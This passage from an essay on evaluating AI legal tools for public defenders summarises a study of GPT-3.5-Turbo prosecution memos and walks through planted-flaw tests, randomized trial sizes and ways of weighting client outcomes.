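A tool that writes memos is harder to score, because a memo can be fluent and accurate but leave out the fact that would win the case. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They took 20 real police reports about shoplifting and drug offenses from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, and wrote a second version of each report that contained a legal flaw. Eight flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency, four were moderate, such as doubtful evidence, and eight were severe, such as police arresting the wrong person.

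The researchers also varied the suspect's name and race, and whether the request came from a prosecutor or a defense lawyer. Some prompts were short and others gave detailed instructions. The model wrote over 140,000 memos, each scored on a 100-point scale for how strongly the case pointed toward prosecution. Scores above 50 favored filing charges. These approximate averages come from the coefficients in the study's regression.

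| Flaw in the report | Detailed defense prompt | Detailed prosecution prompt | Short defense prompt | Short prosecution prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 81 | 85 | 88 |
| Minor | 70 | 77 | 83 | 86 |
| Moderate | 68 | 75 | 84 | 85 |
| Severe | 39 | 49 | 70 | 60 |

The suspect's race made almost no difference. A moderate flaw lowered the score by about 6 points at most, and with short prompts even a severe flaw left the average above 50. In one report, police stopped a man only for handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched him and found crack cocaine. The model recommended prosecution because of the seriousness of the offense and did not flag the search. Of the memos that mentioned a legal problem, 36 percent still favored prosecution.

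The scores under the defense prompts are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because those prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do and did not ask the model to argue for the client. A score of 74 could be an accurate forecast, but the researchers did not compare the scores with what prosecutors did in these cases. It is more worrying that the scores changed little in response to legal flaws, because a good forecast should also change when the evidence is likely to be thrown out. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also far weaker than current models, so the size of any lean may be different in tools on sale now.

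The study still identifies a risk for developers who use a general model to draft memos. A busy lawyer who reads that her client will probably face prosecution may not reopen the police report to look for a flaw the memo left out.

The risk is greater when a general model does the grading. Developers often have one language model score another's answers because lawyers' time is expensive. If the grader gives little weight to an illegal stop, advice that misses it will score almost as well as advice that finds it, and training on those scores will do little to teach a tool to look for it. Using the same model to draft and grade makes this worse, since it is likely to overlook the same flaws in both roles. Even the New Jersey researchers used GPT-4o to discard paragraphs before anyone read them, and they list this as a possible source of bias in their test.

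### A test for missed defenses

An office can adapt the planted flaws to test a defense tool directly. Lawyers would make two copies of each closed case file and plant a flaw in one. Some flaws should appear in the body-camera video but not in the police report, as in the driver's case. The tool would then advise on every file as if for the defense. It would get credit for finding the flaw, naming a motion that fits and changing its plea advice accordingly.

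Counting false alarms requires the clean copies. Suppose Tool X flags 90 percent of the flawed files and 60 percent of the clean ones, while Tool Y flags 80 percent and 10 percent. Among 1,000 real cases, perhaps 100 have a serious flaw.

| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws found | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 540 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are real | 14% | 47% |

Tool X finds ten more real flaws, but a lawyer who has checked six false alarms in a row may stop checking. The office might still prefer Tool X for murder cases, where missing a defense could mean a life sentence and the lawyer has more time to check.

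The same files can test a grader. The evaluator gives the grader two memos about one case, identical except that one leaves out the illegal search, and sees which memo it scores higher. Lawyers should keep the files private and write new ones regularly, or the flaws could end up in a model's training data. The test covers only the defenses its writers thought of.

### Running a randomized trial

A tool can pass all these tests and still not help clients, because lawyers may ignore it. To measure its effect on clients, an office needs to assign it at random. It could randomize by case, so that a lawyer has the tool for some clients but not others, or by lawyer, so that each lawyer has it for all her clients or for none.

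Randomizing by case compares clients of the same lawyer, but the tool's effects can spill over into cases without it. If the tool shows a lawyer that one officer's searches are often illegal, she will start checking that officer's searches for all her clients. She may also spend the hours it saves on clients without the tool. Both would make the tool look less useful than it is. But if she neglected the cases without the tool because they are slower, the tool would appear to help even if the clients with it gained nothing.

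Randomizing by lawyer avoids most of this, although lawyers still talk to each other. It requires more cases because some lawyers get better results than others, and one group may end up with more of the better lawyers.

The office should write down its main outcome before the trial starts, along with the date it will count the results. If a tool has no effect and the evaluator checks 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look like a real effect, which the vendor could then advertise. The office should also compare the groups as assigned, whether or not lawyers opened the tool, and keep the same version of the tool throughout the trial.

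### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose the main outcome is dismissal, the current rate is 53 percent, and the office wants to detect a rise of 2.4 percentage points, the effect of a lawyer one standard deviation above average in Travis County. It needs roughly this many cases in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.53 × 0.47 + 0.554 × 0.446] ÷ 0.024² ≈ 6,800

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent if the tool has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much dismissals vary by chance. The last number is the square of the difference the office wants to detect, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

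| True rise in the dismissal rate | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 |
| 5 points | 1,500 |
| 2.4 points | 6,800 |
| 1.2 points | 27,000 |

An office that closes 2,000 such cases a year would need almost seven years to reach 13,600, and the tool would be obsolete long before then. If lawyers opened the tool in only half of their assigned cases, the 2.4-point effect would shrink to 1.2 points and the trial would need 27,000 cases per group. If spillover gave clients without the tool a 0.6-point gain, because their lawyers had learned from it, the difference would be 1.8 points and the trial would need about 12,000 cases per group.

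For a trial randomized by lawyer, the office multiplies the number of cases by this factor:

1 + (cases per lawyer − 1) × share of the variation that is due to the lawyer

That share was only about 0.2 percent in Travis County, judging by the value-added scores. With 100 cases per lawyer, the factor is about 1.23, so each group needs roughly 8,400 cases, or 84 lawyers, and few offices are that large.

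Several offices could run one trial together, which would also show whether the tool works outside the place where its developer built it. The Council on Criminal Justice notes that the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose and with how much oversight. A single office could instead choose a main outcome that the tool affects more strongly, such as whether the lawyer reviewed the video before the client answered the plea offer. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent would take about 390 cases per group. The office would then have to infer from a surrogate index or earlier research that clients benefit.

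### One weighted index

When a trial's results conflict, someone has to decide what to do. Suppose 100 similar clients used each of two hypothetical tools, C and D. Eighty would spend up to 100 days in jail to avoid a conviction. The other 20 would spend up to 1,000 days, mostly because a conviction could get them deported. Tool C gives everyone the same kind of advice. Tool D adjusts its advice to the client's goals, but in 6 percent of cases it advised on a plea before anyone had recorded those goals.

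| | Tool C | Tool D |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted, all clients | 45% | 50% |
| Average days locked up, all clients | 60 | 45 |
| Convicted, the 80 clients | 45% | 55% |
| Average days locked up, the 80 clients | 60 | 35 |
| Convicted, the 20 clients | 45% | 30% |
| Average days locked up, the 20 clients | 60 | 85 |
| Goals recorded before plea advice | 100% | 94% |

The simplest method is a single index, which converts every measure into one unit and adds them up. If the office decides that a conviction is as bad as 200 days in jail, the average client's total is 60 + 0.45 × 200 = 150 days with Tool C and 45 + 0.50 × 200 = 145 days with Tool D, so the office buys Tool D. The totals are equal at a weight of 300 days, and at any higher weight the office buys Tool C. At 400 days, for example, the totals are 240 for Tool C and 245 for Tool D.

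An index always ranks one tool highest, and a developer can train on it. It also makes the office state its trade-offs where a defender or a client can object to them. But nobody can show that a weight of 400 is right and 200 is wrong, and a vendor could lobby for the weight that favors its product. A gain on one measure can also cancel out a serious loss on another. If the index included time saved, enough saved lawyer hours could offset an extra month in jail in a tool's score.

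### Weights chosen by each client

The office could instead score each client's result with his own weight. For the 80 clients, a conviction counts as 100 days, so the loss per client is 105 days with Tool C and 90 with Tool D. For the other 20, a conviction counts as 1,000 days, and the loss per client is 510 days with Tool C and 385 with Tool D.

Both groups do better with Tool D by their own standards, but an office using the index with a weight of 400 would have bought Tool C. Tool D lets more of the 80 clients accept convictions that they mind less than jail, and helps more of the 20 avoid convictions that they dread. The index doesn't count the benefit of distinguishing between the two groups because it applies the same weight to every client.

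This method fits the rule that the client sets the goal, but the weights are hard to collect. Few people have thought about how many days in jail a conviction is worth, and a client who has just spent his first night in a cell may answer differently a week later. A lawyer should ask the client before the tool gives any advice, so the tool can't influence the answer.

Extreme answers are another problem. If one client said he would rather spend 100 years in prison than be convicted, he would account for nearly as much of Tool C's total cost as the other 99 clients together. The office could cap the weights, or have every client divide 100 points among the possible results so that each client has the same total influence. Either fix requires the office to make a judgment, which the method was supposed to avoid.

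### A panel of outcomes with fixed limits

With a panel, the office reports each outcome separately and rejects any tool that breaks certain limits, however well it does elsewhere. It could set these limits:

- The tool gives no plea advice until the client's goals are on file.
- Every client hears about every formal offer before it expires.
- The tool finds at least 80 percent of the severe flaws in the missed-defense test.
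- Clients with the tool don't spend more days locked up than clients without it, within a margin that the office sets before the trial.

Suppose both tools meet the last three requirements. Tool D fails the first because it gave advice before it had the client's goals in 6 percent of cases. Tool C passes because it always asks for the goals, although it then ignores the answers. The office could catch this by giving each tool the same file twice, once for a client who wants to go home today and once for a client who fears deportation. A tool fails this test if it gives the same advice both times when the right choice differs, as Tool C would. Tool D's developer could fix its problem by blocking plea advice until someone fills in the goals.

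The main advantage of fixed limits is that saved hours can't make up for a plea offer the client never heard about. But the exact limits are arbitrary, and a tool that finds 79 percent of the flaws is hardly worse than one that finds 80. In a small test, luck alone could also give either tool the wrong result. A vendor has little reason to improve a tool once it has passed. If several tools pass, the panel doesn't rank them, so the office still needs a way to choose. It could apply the limits first and then compare the remaining tools using the clients' own weights.

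### Scorecards that defense agencies already use

Defense agencies have built sets of measures for their lawyers, though not for AI. North Carolina officials ranked counties by case results when choosing where to test flat fees. Such a ranking can identify a county with poor results, but it doesn't show whether the lawyers caused them.

*Answering Gideons Call Project Recommendations* (2024), from the Massachusetts public defense agency CPCS, describes a project covering adult criminal defense, juvenile delinquency, child protection and mental health cases. The agency set out to identify the best practices in each area, then find indicators that matched them, and only then check whether its case-tracking systems could report those indicators. An office choosing measures for a tool could follow the same order, because starting with the data it already had would probably lead it to measure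 convictions and closed cases.

Agencies testing a tool together would also need to agree beforehand on how to count cases and staff. For example, Justice Counts' *Defense*, part of a national effort to standardize criminal justice data, defines caseload as the number of people with open criminal cases divided by the number of staff carrying such cases. It leaves out staff on leave whose cases a colleague is covering. If one person has two cases, it counts them separately when the court appointed the lawyer on different dates.

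### When one client's gain is another's loss

All three methods can hide trades that help some clients by harming another. Suppose a prosecutor offers to drop five clients' minor cases if a sixth pleads guilty and serves a year. The office's average outcome might improve, but the sixth client would be worse off. The American Bar Association's model rules bar a lawyer from joining in a group plea deal for several clients unless each gives informed consent in writing. A tool could make the same kind of trade less visibly, for example by advising one client not to file a motion because it would annoy a prosecutor whose goodwill helps the others. An evaluator can use averages to compare tools, but a tool's advice in a case should depend only on that client's interests.

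The conflict between minimizing total prison time and serving each client is clearest with codefendants. In an invented case, Ana and Ben have separate lawyers who use the same tool. If neither testifies against the other, Ana gets three years and Ben gets four. If Ana testifies, she gets one year and Ben gets eight. A tool that minimized total prison time would recommend that Ana stay silent, because seven years is less than nine. Following that advice would add two years to her sentence for Ben's benefit. Her lawyer's duty is to her, so the tool should score her options by her result alone and have no access to Ben's file. Some clients would refuse to testify out of loyalty or fear, and Ana should make that choice herself.

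Unequal benefits by race are hard to detect in a trial. If a third of clients are Black and two-thirds are White, detecting a 2.4-point gap between the tool's effects on the two groups takes about 30,000 cases per trial group, four and a half times as many as detecting an overall effect of that size. Finding no significant difference by race in a smaller trial is little evidence that the benefits are equal. The office can more easily give the tool identical files with different names and races, as Pulvino and colleagues did. This test would catch a tool that treats the same facts differently by race, but would miss a problem that starts earlier, such as less accurate software transcription of some accents.

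Prosecutors can also respond to a tool in ways that affect clients who don't have it. Suppose plea offers average 12 months before a study of the tool starts. During the study, prosecutors offer clients with the tool an average of 10 months and compensate by offering the others 13. An evaluator comparing the two groups would see a three-month benefit. But if the groups are equal in size, the average offer has fallen by only half a month, and the clients without the tool are worse off than before.

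The office can check for this by comparing plea offers to clients without the tool with offers made before the trial of the tool began. A better design would introduce the tool to whole courthouses in random order, so the comparison would include clients whose prosecutors haven't yet adapted to it. Prosecutors may still respond differently once every defender has the tool, or once they have better software themselves. Pulvino and colleagues report that companies already sell AI drafting tools to prosecutors, so an office should keep recording plea offers after the trial of the tool ends.
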